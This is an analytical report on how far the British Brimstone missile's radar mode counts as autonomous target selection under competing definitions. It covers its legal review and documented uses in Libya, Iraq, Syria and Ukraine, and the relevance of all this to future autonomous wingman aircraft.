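Britain used to define autonomy far more narrowly. In a 2017 doctrine publication, since withdrawn, the Ministry of Defence described fully autonomous weapon systems as machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" and capable of "deciding a course of action without depending on human oversight and control". Marsh quotes a prediction from an earlier version, published in 2011, that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware". No missile comes close to meeting either description. Brimstone's software, for example, has no representation of why the commander wants the tanks destroyed.

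The British definition measured something different from the others. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three things people mean by autonomy: how much a machine depends on a human controller, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs by itself. A landmine, for example, is extremely simple but needs nobody's permission to explode. The American and Red Cross definitions are about a task, target selection, and whether a person takes part in it. The British one was mostly about complexity. Marsh reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that a machine could have sole responsibility for selecting and firing at targets while falling far short of human understanding. Watts adds that the British standard was possibly unattainable, and that its difference from other countries' definitions made it harder for Britain to lead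 international talks.

Britain did not use even its own terms consistently. The RAF described Brimstone as "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". In its 2011 paper, the ministry wrote that the same missile "probably" achieves a degree of autonomous operation in certain environments. Presumably the RAF meant that the pilot could launch the missile and leave, while the ministry meant a machine with something closer to a mind.

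Watts recommended moving towards the American definitions, but their boundaries are easy to blur. Watts describes semi-autonomous weapons as including homing munitions that attack "prespecified target categories". The American directive rules this out, because a category is not a specific group. If attacking a category were enough, any Brimstone fired into any box would be semi-autonomous, and so would a wingman patrolling a whole province for tanks.

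### Target profiles

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, suggested a way around these arguments in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes. The paper sets aside the word "autonomous" and starts from a process that all the weapons in dispute share. A sensor produces data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a certain time and place if the analysis meets a set of conditions called the target profile. A commander using a traditional gun or bomb judges that the target is in a certain place and applies force to that "where and when". A weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what", and the commander does not specify the exact time and place.

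Moyes illustrates the idea with mines. The profile of a typical anti-personnel mine is any weight over ten kilograms, and that of an anti-vehicle mine is any weight over 150. The intended targets are enemy soldiers and enemy vehicles, but a child weighs more than ten kilograms and a school bus more than 150. The profile and the intended targets only partly overlap, and much of the danger comes from things that fit the profile but are not intended targets. Brimstone's profile is much narrower than a mine's, but it also only partly overlaps with the intended targets. The unpublished false-match rate would help to measure this mismatch.

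This approach counts "certain guided missiles" and sensor-fuzed weapons, along with mines and missile defences. Radar mode clearly belongs on the list. Laser mode is less obvious. It also steers by a sensor, but a person has looked at the object and marked where the missile should strike.

When the software selects a vehicle, it determines only whether the vehicle matches the target profile. Enemark makes a related point that sensing an object with the size and shape of a rifle does not involve judging who is carrying it, or why. Likewise, a radar match does not establish that a tank's crew are still fighting, or that the tank is not a wreck. No missile selects targets in the sense of judging that something is a proper thing to attack, because the crew who fire it make that judgement in advance for whatever the profile might match. Brimstone does select targets in the weaker sense of determining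 which object to strike. The precedent argument uses the word in this weaker sense and should not draw support from the stronger one.

Moyes's paper proposes prohibiting weapons that can change their own target profiles, those whose profiles people cannot effectively understand, and those that target people. It would allow other weapons with target profiles if users understand the weapon and control where and for how long it operates. The proposal separates the question of whether a weapon selects targets from the question of whether it is acceptable, which many of the rival definitions treat as one.

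### Brimstone as an autonomous weapon

Marsh relied on the RAF's own account of radar mode to find that Brimstone met the campaigners' definitions of an autonomous weapon. Sharkey had defined a fully autonomous lethal robot as one that operates in an open and unstructured environment and uses sensor data to move, select targets and fire without human supervision. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used nearly the same words as the American directive and stressed that the robot has an autonomous "choice" of target.

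Radar mode fits these definitions closely, though not perfectly. A search box with fixed start and stop distances is much more structured than the environment Sharkey described. But it is hard to see how Heyns's wording could exclude radar mode, unless "select" means selecting something broader than a vehicle.

Marsh argued that anyone drafting a ban would have to settle in technical detail what counts as fully autonomous, since the existing wording covered a missile that had been in service for nine years. Drafters would also have to watch for governments that supported a ban but set the threshold for full autonomy as high as Britain's, because such a ban would probably not cover any machine that anyone could build in the foreseeable future. Marsh also saw a paradox in a very high threshold. Campaigners object to killer robots because robots cannot make ethical judgements as people can,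 yet a machine with human-level understanding presumably could.

The other two consequences were political. Governments are reluctant to give up weapons they already own, so campaigners would have to either explain why Brimstone was not militarily essential or exempt it. The campaign had also concentrated on drones and ground robots, while the machines that actually selected targets were missiles with one narrow job, which do not look like what people think of as robots. Marsh worried that this would make it hard to capture the public's imagination. It also makes public indifference to Brimstone poor evidence that people had considered machine selection and found nothing wrong with it.

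The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had the same difficulty when it tried to count autonomous weapons. Its report, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), leaves guided munitions out of the main count because people normally assign them a target before launch, but it names Brimstone as an exception already in operation. The appendix lists air-defence systems, robotic sentry guns and loitering weapons "with autonomous engagement", but only a "non-representative sample" of guided munitions. The summary, however, describes loitering weapons as the only offensive type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously.

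These statements are compatible if the summary is about whole types of weapon, since guided munitions as a type do not select targets. But the summary does not prove that no missile does so, because the sorting rule excluded nearly all missiles before anyone examined them individually.

### Horowitz and Scharre against Gubrud

In November 2014, Scharre and Horowitz pointed out in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that homing torpedoes and similar munitions had existed since the Second World War and that nearly every modern military used them. They asked whether these were "killer robots" too, and clearly thought not. Scharre had led the group that drafted the American directive of 2012. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who supported a ban, replied the next month in *Killer Robots and Laser-Guided Bombs*. Scharre and Horowitz later summarised the opposing view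 as being that a homing munition selects its own target because it has a seeker that finds one.

They answered in the 2015 paper that if a seeker were enough to make a weapon autonomous, such weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole discussion would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". They therefore reworded the usual definition so that a weapon is autonomous if its purpose is to find and attack particular targets that no person has decided to attack. This definition depends on what the person who fires the weapon has decided, rather than on whether the weapon has a seeker.

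Their model case was the German Zaunkönig torpedo. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. A submarine's crew found an enemy ship, aimed at it, and used the microphones to correct the aim, rather than sending the torpedo off to look for ships. Scharre and Horowitz describe modern air-to-air missiles in much the same way. The pilot may never see the enemy aircraft, and the missile may carry no data about that aircraft. The missile flies to a point and searches for anything that meets its parameters, so the pilot has to make sure that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the search begins.

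They also argued that nobody would fire a guided missile without knowing of a specific target, because a missile that reaches an area with no target in front of it will run out of fuel. Their example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars. It has a range of 90 kilometres and a speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, which is too short a time to patrol.

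Brimstone fits this argument fairly well. At its speed it would cross a search box four kilometres long in less than twelve seconds, so a crew could not sensibly fire it with only a slim chance of finding a target. But the argument shows only that the crew must expect to find targets in the box, not that they must know which ones. It also depends on targets being scarce. Against as many Soviet tanks as the RAF originally expected to face, Brimstone would have been quite useful without a specific target.

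The remark about fuss for nothing is weaker than it looks, because the age of a practice does not settle whether it was acceptable. Landmines are older than homing torpedoes, and many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines. A campaigner could reply that the fuss was overdue.

Using this definition to test the precedent argument would also be circular. Scharre and Horowitz start from the premise that autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, "generally do not exist today", and they reject definitions that capture large numbers of existing weapons. That is a reasonable way to focus a debate about future technology, but a definition designed to exclude existing missiles cannot be evidence that those missiles do not select targets.

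Gubrud's side has a difficulty too, because if every homing weapon selects its target, the word "select" no longer distinguishes a torpedo aimed at one visible ship from a Brimstone searching a valley that no one can see into. Scharre and Horowitz were right that what the person knew and decided matters, but they were less convincing in treating the person's decision about a group as if it settled every choice within the group.

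### Tanks, ships and submunitions

The simplest hard case is a single radar-mode missile fired at one tank that the pilot has seen. The pilot selected that tank and the seeker only has to find it again, so the attack is clearly semi-autonomous under the American definitions and falls outside the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. But if a second tank pulls up beside the first during the flight, the missile may hit the second one instead. The software would then be determining which tank to destroy, even though it was operating in the same way as before.

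In a column attack, the crew pick the formation and the missiles count off the vehicles. The directive lists a formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the crew have selected the target under the American definitions. They have not done so under the Red Cross's definition, because they do not know which vehicle any missile will hit. If there are as many missiles as tanks and every missile works, this makes little practical difference, since all the tanks will be hit. If there are three missiles and six tanks, the software's count determines which tank crews survive.

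Under the American directive, an area attack may or may not count as selection by an operator. If a surveillance drone has watched ten tanks drive into a wood and the crew fit the search areas to the wood, they have selected a particular group. If they know only that enemy armour tends to operate in the district, they have selected a class of target in a place, which the directive does not accept as selection by an operator. The missiles, settings and flight could be identical in both attacks, so anyone classifying them would need to read the intelligence file. Watts similarly complains that outside research on autonomous weapons usually cannot establish how a system should be classed, because nobody outside can verify what the operator did.

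Anti-ship missiles raise the same questions over larger areas. Marsh notes that many have ranges of more than 100 kilometres, so the target moves while the missile is in the air. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres. In that time, a ship making 30 knots can travel about five kilometres in any direction. Without an update in flight, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of 83 square kilometres. Doubling the range doubles the flight time and quadruples the circle's area.

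Suppose other ships matching the profile are scattered at random, averaging one per 1,000 square kilometres. The chance that the circle contains none of them is e to the power of minus the expected number inside it, which is 92 per cent for the 100-kilometre shot and 72 per cent for the 200-kilometre shot. Both crews may have done everything they could to "maximize the probability" that only the intended ship was in view. The directive sets no figure at which the longer shot would stop being semi-autonomous.

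How to describe a particular missile also depends on what the crew know about the target. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile and its air-launched relative, the Joint Strike Missile, use an infrared seeker and a library of ships. Marsh quotes the maker's claim that the Joint Strike Missile can identify targets "to ship class level". That is precise, but a class is still a type, so recognising it does not determine which of two frigates of the same class to hit. MBDA advertises the radar seeker on one version of the French Exocet as able "to discriminate and select targets at sea". The manufacturer is using a word that governments avoid, "select", although a sales brochure is a poor guide to legal categories.

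The American LRASM (Long Range Anti-Ship Missile) shows how a better seeker can leave fewer decisions to the machine. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says it can find a particular ship within a group. If it does this reliably, a person selects the ship and the software recognises it. In 2014, though, the New York Times described a trial in which the missile lost contact with its operators and then decided which of three ships to attack. Choosing among three ships can look the same to an observer as recognising an assigned one. The difference is whether the missile would have attacked either of the other two if the assigned ship had been absent.

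Scharre and Horowitz themselves count one anti-ship missile as autonomous, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States held in the 1980s and retired in the 1990s. It could fly a search pattern, and they class it as a loitering munition. They acknowledge that such a weapon's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary guided missile, but they put it in a different category because of how long it searches and how much area it covers.

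Sensor-fuzed submunitions are small warheads that a bomb or shell releases over a group of vehicles. Each warhead fires when its sensor detects something like a vehicle, and no one assigns it a particular tank. Scharre and Horowitz regard the weapon as semi-autonomous because it cannot search an area of several kilometres and is useless unless the crew know of a group to drop it on. Article 36 counts the same weapon among those that apply force to a "what". Of all these cases, it is the closest to a Brimstone area attack, but the submunitions have much less room to find something the crew never had in mind.

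| Case | Who selects on the American definitions | Autonomous on the Red Cross definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Brimstone at one seen tank | The pilot | No, if no other match is in the box |
| Brimstone column attack | The crew, by choosing the formation | Yes, as to the individual vehicle |
| Brimstone area attack | The crew if they know of a particular group, otherwise the missile | Yes |
| Naval Strike Missile | The crew if they have found a particular ship or flotilla | Yes, if several ships of the class are in view |
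| LRASM | The crew if they assign a ship | No, if it attacks only the assigned ship |
| Exocet | The crew if their knowledge of the target is recent enough | Yes, if several ships match |
| Sensor-fuzed submunitions | The crew, by choosing the group | Yes, as to the individual vehicle |

Every weapon in the table uses a target profile when it searches for itself, and none meets Britain's former definition.

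### A convoy nobody has counted

Much now depends on what counts as a specific target group. Suppose a drone's camera shows dust and headlights on a desert road, and analysts conclude that a convoy of armoured vehicles is moving north but do not know whether it has five vehicles or fifteen. The directive requires a "discrete group" and does not mention numbers, so on its face the convoy qualifies.

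That seems right as far as it goes. People often pick out a group without counting its members, and "the convoy on the coast road at dawn" can refer to exactly one convoy. But it matters more whether the group has a boundary that does not depend on the missile's own profile. Suppose someone points to a burnt-out vehicle after the attack and asks whether it belonged to the convoy. If the crew could answer from what they knew beforehand, for example because the convoy was alone on the road and a drone had followed it all the way, then they had selected a specific group. If they could say only that the vehicle matched the profile and was inside the box, then the supposed group was only a class of target in an area. The directive excludes a general class from the definition, and drawing a box around the class does not obviously turn it into a group.

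A convoy can pass this test and soon afterwards fail it by entering a town, splitting up or mixing with civilian lorries. The crew would still have the same convoy in mind, but the description would no longer distinguish its vehicles from others, so the software would have to do so by comparing echoes.

Counting also matters in practice because any missiles left over may find other targets. If a crew fires twelve missiles at a convoy of eight vehicles, four are spare. Unless those four attack vehicles that other missiles are already attacking, they will keep searching the box for anything else that matches. They will hit whatever matching objects the crew failed to exclude, or destroy themselves if there are none. Marsh reports only that a British salvo at a convoy in Libya in 2011 destroyed "seven or eight" vehicles, so the number was apparently uncertain even afterwards.

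A convoy can therefore be a specific target group even if nobody has counted its vehicles, but only while something other than the missile's software distinguishes it from its surroundings. The crew selects the convoy as a whole but does not decide whether a particular radar echo comes from it.

### How much of the first step survives

Under the American definitions, the first step of the precedent argument is false when the crew use radar mode to attack a known tank or a distinct column, because a person has selected the target. It is true when the crew fire into an area where they only expect to find tanks. The directive would then treat the missile as autonomous, so a state that follows the directive could not say it had accepted that use as ordinary homing.

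More of the step holds under the Red Cross's definition, which supports it for column and area attacks but not for a shot at one seen tank with nothing similar nearby. Under the campaigners' definitions that Marsh used, the step holds for radar mode in general. Article 36's approach supports it in the limited sense that a match with a profile, rather than a person's view of the object, triggers the strike. The missile would not count as autonomous under Britain's former definition, but that has no bearing on whether the software determines which vehicle to hit, and a machine could do that without understanding anything.

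The first step would survive almost all of these objections if it were limited to the claim that Brimstone's software can determine which object to strike and which to leave alone, within an area and against a type of target that people have set. Scharre and Horowitz could accept that description of the seeker but deny that it amounts to selecting a target. The description is enough for the precedent argument, as long as the third step is limited to the same ability in the wingman.

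Defenders of Brimstone cannot change their definition of selecting a target partway through the argument. A government may say that Brimstone is unremarkable because the crew select the target when they select the column. It may instead say, as Carns did, that British missiles already identify targets and strike them. If it uses the first account to reassure people about the missile, it cannot then cite the missile as a precedent for a wingman that selects targets no person has selected.

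## How far the radar mode has been accepted

The second step of the precedent argument is that states have accepted, as lawful and proper, a missile that selects the vehicle it hits. Britain has certainly accepted Brimstone as a weapon, but it is less clear that it has accepted radar mode as a general way of fighting. Public sources describe only one British attack in that mode, near the Libyan town of Sebha in 2011. In Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, rules of engagement prevented crews from using the mode, so they fired the same missile under laser guidance.

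### What would count as acceptance

A government can accept a weapon by deciding that it is lawful, paying for it or firing it in war. Other governments can accept it by not objecting. These different kinds of evidence don't all support the same conclusion.

A legal review can clear a weapon for some circumstances and not for others. A purchase shows what a ministry expected to need. Britain expected to need Brimstone against Soviet armour, although it signed the contract in 1996, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Combat use is better evidence because commanders have to answer for the results, but it only covers the conditions in which they chose to fire. Silence from other governments is the weakest evidence, because international lawyers generally treat it as acceptance only if those governments knew enough to react and had some reason to.

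The number of states buying Brimstone does not show how many approve of its radar mode. Think Defence records that Spain decided in 2023 to put Brimstone 3 on its Typhoons and that Germany followed in 2024. Both were choosing a missile with three modes, and they may have wanted it mainly for its laser guidance. In discussing French and American interest after the Libyan war, Lake's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* lists the missile's attractions as precision, a small warhead and the ability to hit moving targets.

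### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, after awarding the Brimstone contract but before the missile entered service, so the duty applied to at least the later stages of the project.

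The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes Britain's legal reviews of weapons. Serving military lawyers review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. They ask for trial results, including live firings and computer modelling, and two lawyers sign the advice. Software that processes target data also needs a review, as does any change in a system's use or capability. The lawyers may record limits on how the armed forces can use the weapon.

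If the ministry followed this process throughout Brimstone's life, lawyers have reviewed the missile many times, including when the RAF added the laser, when boats joined the target library and when each later version arrived. The laser upgrade was urgent, and lawyers may give their first advice on urgent purchases orally. But the document describes the practice of 2016 and does not mention Brimstone, and no review of the missile appears to be public. The campaign group Article 36 noted in *Killer Robots* (2013) that Britain does not publish its weapon reviews. The ministry says this is because they contain classified material about performance.

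Brimstone presumably passed its legal review, since the ministry is unlikely to have kept a missile for 21 years if its own lawyers thought it unlawful. But the lawyers could have cleared radar mode for any attack that complied with the rules of engagement, or only for attacks on armoured formations well away from civilians. In either case, the ministry could truthfully say that the weapon had passed. The precedent argument depends on which limits, if any, the lawyers recorded, and those are secret.

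Article 36 also argued that if Britain requires human involvement before a weapon can pass legal review, its lawyers need a definition of that involvement, which the government had not provided. In 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked about guidance on the acceptability of particular weapons, and Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, cited the treaty duty in reply. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) reproduces the exchange. By that answer, a weapon is acceptable if it has passed its legal review. But the second step of the precedent argument is that states have found the missile proper as well as lawful.

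A British review would in any case be weak evidence of whether other countries accept the radar mode. The UK Ministry of Defence reviews weapons even when an ally has already reviewed them, because states have different obligations and interpret the same obligation differently. For the same reasons, an ally need not accept Britain's conclusion about Brimstone.

### Which modes crews have used

| Operation | Guidance | Evidence for the mode |
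|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Laser, single shots | Ministry statement; rules of engagement |
| Libya, March to mid-September 2011 | Laser, single shots | Ministry statement |
| Sebha, Libya, 15 September 2011 | Radar, 22 or 24 missiles | Ministry statement |
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | Apparently laser | Press account of the rules of engagement |
| Ukraine, spring 2022 | Probably radar | Photographs and video of the missiles |
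| Ukraine, from autumn 2022 | Unknown | Newer missiles offer both kinds of guidance |

### Afghanistan and the laser upgrade

Britain could have had a laser-guided Brimstone earlier. Its manufacturer at the time, Alenia Marconi Systems, suggested one to the ministry in 2000, but Think Defence reports that nothing came of it. The missile that entered service five years later had only a radar seeker.

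In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until the moment of impact. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* illustrates the worry about the radar mode by saying that a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to the radar. Watching is useful only if the person watching can intervene. If a child runs into the picture, an operator guiding a missile by laser can move the laser spot onto empty ground, and the missile will follow it. A crew watching a radar-mode missile would have had no such control, so the RAF could not use the missile as designed.

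The ministry issued an urgent requirement in 2007 and signed a contract that August. The RAF flew the first operational sortie with the upgraded missile over Iraq on 18 December 2008. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* gives 2009 as the year of first operational use, perhaps because nobody fired one on the early sorties. Developing the upgrade cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

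Marsh reasonably concludes from this episode that autonomous target selection suited the Cold War and not a conflict as complex as Afghanistan. But the RAF also wanted a laser because it needed to hit buildings and other unarmoured targets, and the Taliban had practically no tanks. Lake describes Brimstones striking moving motorcycles and individual fighters in cover, neither of which was in the radar's library of armoured vehicles. Radar mode would therefore have been of little use in Afghanistan even under permissive rules.

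The rules also do not show that anyone in the ministry thought radar mode was illegal there, because commanders and ministers can make rules of engagement stricter than the law for political reasons. Britain keeps the rules confidential, so this report has to rely on journalists' accounts of them.

### The Sebha salvo

British crews first fired Brimstone in radar mode in combat on 15 September 2011, during NATO's air campaign in Libya. The Ministry of Defence announced the strike the next day in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011). Tornados had flown from southern Italy to Sebha at dawn, after reports that Muammar Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians there. The crews fired "some two-dozen missiles" in salvoes at a large concentration of armoured vehicles that NATO had located, and radar guided each missile to a separate target. Until then, according to the ministry, crews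 in Libya and Afghanistan had fired Brimstones one at a time under laser guidance.

The sources differ slightly on the numbers. Lake describes two Tornados firing 24 missiles. The first fired six, the second fired all twelve of its missiles, and the first then fired its other six. Think Defence gives 22 missiles, including one salvo of twelve. The lower figure may leave out two missiles that failed to launch, though no source says so. The ministry reported seven or eight vehicles on fire, and Think Defence reports eight destroyed. Marsh calls the target a convoy, but the ministry did not, and the vehicles may have been parked.

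There was roughly one burning vehicle for every three missiles, which leaves 14 to 17 missiles without a matching burning vehicle, depending on which figures are right. The ministry thought it most likely that the salvo had destroyed or badly damaged more vehicles than were burning. Some missiles may also have hit vehicles that had already been hit, missed, or self-destructed. The ministry was still assessing the damage when it published, and no later assessment appears to be public. Defense Media Network reports a 98 per cent success rate for more than 120 Brimstones fired over Libya, but this is poor evidence of how well radar mode worked. The report is about the laser-equipped version, while Lake and Think Defence both identify the Sebha missiles as the original radar-only type.

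Even less is known about civilian harm. The ministry did not mention any, but it also did not say how far the vehicles were from the town, what else was in the search boxes or where the remaining missiles went. A count of burning vehicles does not show whether a missile hit a farmer's lorry a kilometre away. Even if a full investigation at Sebha had found that none of the 24 missiles hit anything civilian, the true rate of wrongful hits could still have been as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming each shot was independent. Missiles fired at the same group on the same morning are not independent, so the evidence would have been weaker still.

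The published accounts do not explain why the RAF chose radar mode that morning. The obvious reason is that there were many vehicles to hit at once. The salvo was designed for this, whereas a crew using a laser has to keep it on each vehicle in turn. Supply may also have played a part. The RAF's stock of laser-equipped Brimstones had fallen to single figures at one point in the campaign, while it had plenty of the older missiles. If shortage was the reason, Sebha shows that commanders were willing to use radar mode when they had to, but not that they preferred it.

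The setting probably mattered too. On 2 July, one laser-equipped Brimstone destroyed a Libyan tank that had taken shelter in an alleyway in the Djebel Nafusa region, without damaging the surrounding buildings. The ministry's account of the shots before Sebha implies that a person guided that missile with a laser.

The Sebha attack supports the precedent argument less than it appears to, because NATO had already found the vehicles. Under the American definitions, this means the crews selected the target themselves. There is no public record of a British crew firing radar-mode missiles into an area where it only expected to find tanks. Many governments would therefore say that Britain's one documented use involved no machine selection.

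### Iraq and Syria

Between November 2014 and mid-September 2016, the RAF fired 230 Brimstones at Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, about ten times as many as at Sebha. *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016), an article in the magazine *Unmanned Systems Technology*, reports that the rules of engagement required positive visual identification of the target and lock-on before launch. The lock-on requirement rules out radar search, so crews used the laser.

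The rules excluded radar mode against Islamic State even though the group had captured tanks and other armoured vehicles, the kind of target the mode was designed for. This is better evidence of reluctance than Afghanistan. Unmanned Systems Technology gives two reasons: insurgents hid among civilians, and they could exploit any Western mistake for propaganda and recruitment. The second reason is a matter of prudence and does not depend on any objection in principle to machines selecting targets.

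The ministry does not break down its figure of 230 by mode, so it may include a few radar shots made under some exception to the rules. The mode is also uncertain for the first Brimstone that a Typhoon fired in combat, in February 2019, at a boat that Islamic State fighters were using on the Euphrates.

### Ukraine

Britain announced in April 2022 that it would send Brimstone to Ukraine. Ben Wallace, then the defence secretary, told Parliament that any missiles would come from existing stock and be for use on land. Ukrainian crews fired them from an aircraft rack mounted on a truck, a launcher Britain supposedly developed for them, according to The War Zone's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine*. OSMP, an online archive of munitions photographs, records only ground and sea launches up to May 2024.

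The wreckage is the best clue to which guidance mode the Ukrainians used. The Armourer's Bench, a website about weapons, describes remains photographed on 6 May 2022 as those of a Brimstone 1 with a part made in September 2001. An intact missile photographed two days later had parts from 2001 and 2004. The original Brimstone 1 has no laser seeker, so unmodified missiles could only have found their targets by radar. The dates do not rule out modification, because the RAF fitted laser seekers to missiles of the same age. But Militarnyi's *Ukrainian SOF demonstrated the launches of Brimstone missiles* identifies the missiles in an early launch video as Brimstone 1s with an "active seeker", one that transmits its own signal, as the radar does. By autumn 2022 Britain was also sending Brimstone 2, which offers both laser and radar guidance, and no public source shows which the Ukrainians used.

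Ukrainian crews therefore probably fired in radar mode in the spring of 2022, but it is less clear whether they left the missiles to find vehicles that nobody had seen. A video from 17 May, described in the UK Defence Journal's *British Brimstone missiles filmed destroying Russian tanks*, shows two vehicles hit in quick succession, reportedly far behind the front line. If a Ukrainian drone filmed the video and had found the vehicles beforehand, the crew had selected that pair of targets in the American sense, as the Tornado crews had at Sebha.

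In remarks reproduced by RUSI, Bronk called Brimstone the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to that time. Bronk was describing what the missile can do in a grid its operators assign, and cited no particular shot. Bronk added that the missiles communicate with one another to avoid attacking the same target, which is hard to reconcile with the apparent lack of a data link in the 2006 missiles.

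According to Forces News' *Brimstone 2*, the British defence ministry has said that Ukraine is "successfully using the missile" against tanks and other armoured vehicles. The ministry gave no figures for misses or harm to civilians.

Supplying Ukraine was in one respect a stronger act of acceptance than the Sebha strike, because Britain gave another country's army a missile that can select its own targets, to fire under rules of engagement that Britain does not write. But the war in Ukraine is unusually close to the one the RAF had in mind in 1981, with large numbers of Soviet-designed armoured vehicles behind a front line, although civilians still live there too. Supplying the missile for that war does not show that Britain would approve of using radar mode in a city or against insurgents.

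### Clearance for the Protector drone

On 19 October 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that operational clearances were in place for Brimstone 3 on Protector, the RAF's new remotely piloted aircraft (Allison, *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone*, 2026). The clearances came almost a year late. In April 2025 the plan was to field the missile on Protector in late 2025 and on Typhoon in late 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Guided Weapons* (2025). In December 2026 Pollard explained that operational priorities had shifted to Protector and that Typhoon would have to wait until 2027 (Libertad Digital, *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3*, 2026).

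Pollard did not say which modes the clearance covers. According to the UK Defence Journal, the trials that finished in the United States in June tested safe separation, meaning whether the missile leaves the aircraft without endangering it. Such trials do not test how the missile finds its target. MBDA advertises that Brimstone "fully satisfies" the Protector programme's requirements and lists all three modes on the same datasheet, but this does not show that radar mode was among those requirements.

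Protector's crew work from a ground station and can watch a target through the aircraft's cameras, which suits laser guidance. The government told Parliament in 2012 that targets for Reaper, Protector's predecessor, were "always positively identified as legitimate military objectives". If that policy still applies and means that a person has seen each target, Protector crews cannot use radar mode against a column no one has seen. The ministry has not said whether either condition holds. For now, the clearance shows that Britain will put a missile capable of selecting targets on an uncrewed aircraft, but not that Britain will let the missile select them.

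### Accepting the mode or accepting its conditions

The case that Britain has fully accepted radar mode rests mainly on the ministry's behaviour. The ministry kept the mode when it added the laser and has paid to keep it ever since, including through a £400 million contract for new missiles in 2018. Within a day, it publicised the Sebha salvo as a success. People who work on military technology often regard autonomy in missiles as ordinary. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a roboticist and former chief scientific adviser to the ministry, told a Lords committee that modern missiles are "almost necessarily autonomous" because events happen so fast, according to Parliament's transcript. He mentioned a torpedo of 1897 as an early example.

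Other governments' silence is weak evidence that they accepted the radar mode. None of the published accounts of Sebha mentions an official protest, but most of them come from the British government or the trade press, and a diplomatic objection might appear only in UN records. Governments also had no obvious occasion to object. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, 19 months after Sebha, and UN experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. Most governments had probably never considered whether Brimstone selected its own targets.

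Outside government, Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain had given no guidance on how narrowly to define a target profile or an area of use for such weapons. But the group's proposed standard did not obviously rule out what happened at Sebha. The group asked that people have adequate information about the target area, take a positive action to start the attack and be accountable for the result, and it accepted that one attack could include several target objects. The Tornado crews met at least the second condition. They would have had more trouble meeting the group's demand, also part of its proposal, for information on why any specific object had been suggested as a target, because the software compared objects with the target profile after launch.

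Britain's descriptions of its policy also weaken the precedent. In March 2013, when radar-mode missiles were in service and had been used in combat, the defence minister Lord Astor assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* quotes a later assurance from the Ministry of Defence that it does not operate lethal autonomous weapons. Ministers evidently saw no contradiction, presumably because a crew decides when and where to launch Brimstone. But if Britain accepted the missile as a weapon under human control, it did not knowingly make an exception for machine selection, and anyone who cites Brimstone as an accepted autonomous weapon is relying on a description that the ministry rejected.

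The other evidence against full acceptance is that British rules excluded radar mode where civilians and fighters were mixed together. This isn't quite comparable to restricting heavy artillery near civilians, which a defender of the precedent argument could cite as a limit on a fully accepted weapon. Commanders keep artillery away from towns because shells scatter and their blast spreads, but the RAF wanted Brimstone in those places because its warhead was small. The 2008 upgrade changed the seeker and software but not the warhead, so crews could use the same explosive from the same aircraft there, provided that a person rather than the radar picked the target.

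Britain's objection was still a practical one. A seeker that could reliably tell a school bus from a pickup truck full of fighters would have removed part of the worry in Afghanistan, though a person would still have had to decide whether the men in the truck were fighters. The ministry's caution fits equally well with the view that machines may select targets wherever they do it well enough and the view that people must judge every target unless the setting is so simple that no judgment is needed. A 2011 British doctrine note is also compatible with both views. It predicted that Brimstone's technology would help with easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings but not in cities.

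The second step of the precedent argument therefore holds for Britain in a limited form. Britain has accepted that a missile may determine which armoured vehicle to hit when someone has already located the formation and the crew have good reason to think that nothing else in the search box will match. Ukraine has probably accepted at least as much. There is no evidence either way for most other states, so a general claim that "states" have accepted machine selection would rest only on the missile's use on one morning in Libya and wreckage found in Ukraine.

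## From missile to remote carrier to wingman

The third step of the precedent argument is that a wingman which selects targets within limits set by people does nothing different in kind from a missile that does the same. The quickest objection is that a missile is a munition and a wingman is an aircraft, so accepting one implies nothing about the other. Air forces do treat the two differently, storing missiles until they need them and expecting most of their aircraft to return. But several machines now in development don't fit clearly into either category, and one British missile has an entirely different role when its maker replaces the warhead with a jammer.

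### SPEAR and its data link

SPEAR (Selective Precision Effects At Range) weighs about 100 kilograms. Its small turbojet uses fuel more efficiently than Brimstone's rocket motor and gives it a much longer range. Barton (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, gives the published range as 100 kilometres, and The Aviationist (2026) puts it above 140. The missile uses satellite and inertial navigation to reach the target area. For the final approach it has a millimetre-wave radar and a laser seeker, the same two kinds of sensor as the later Brimstones.

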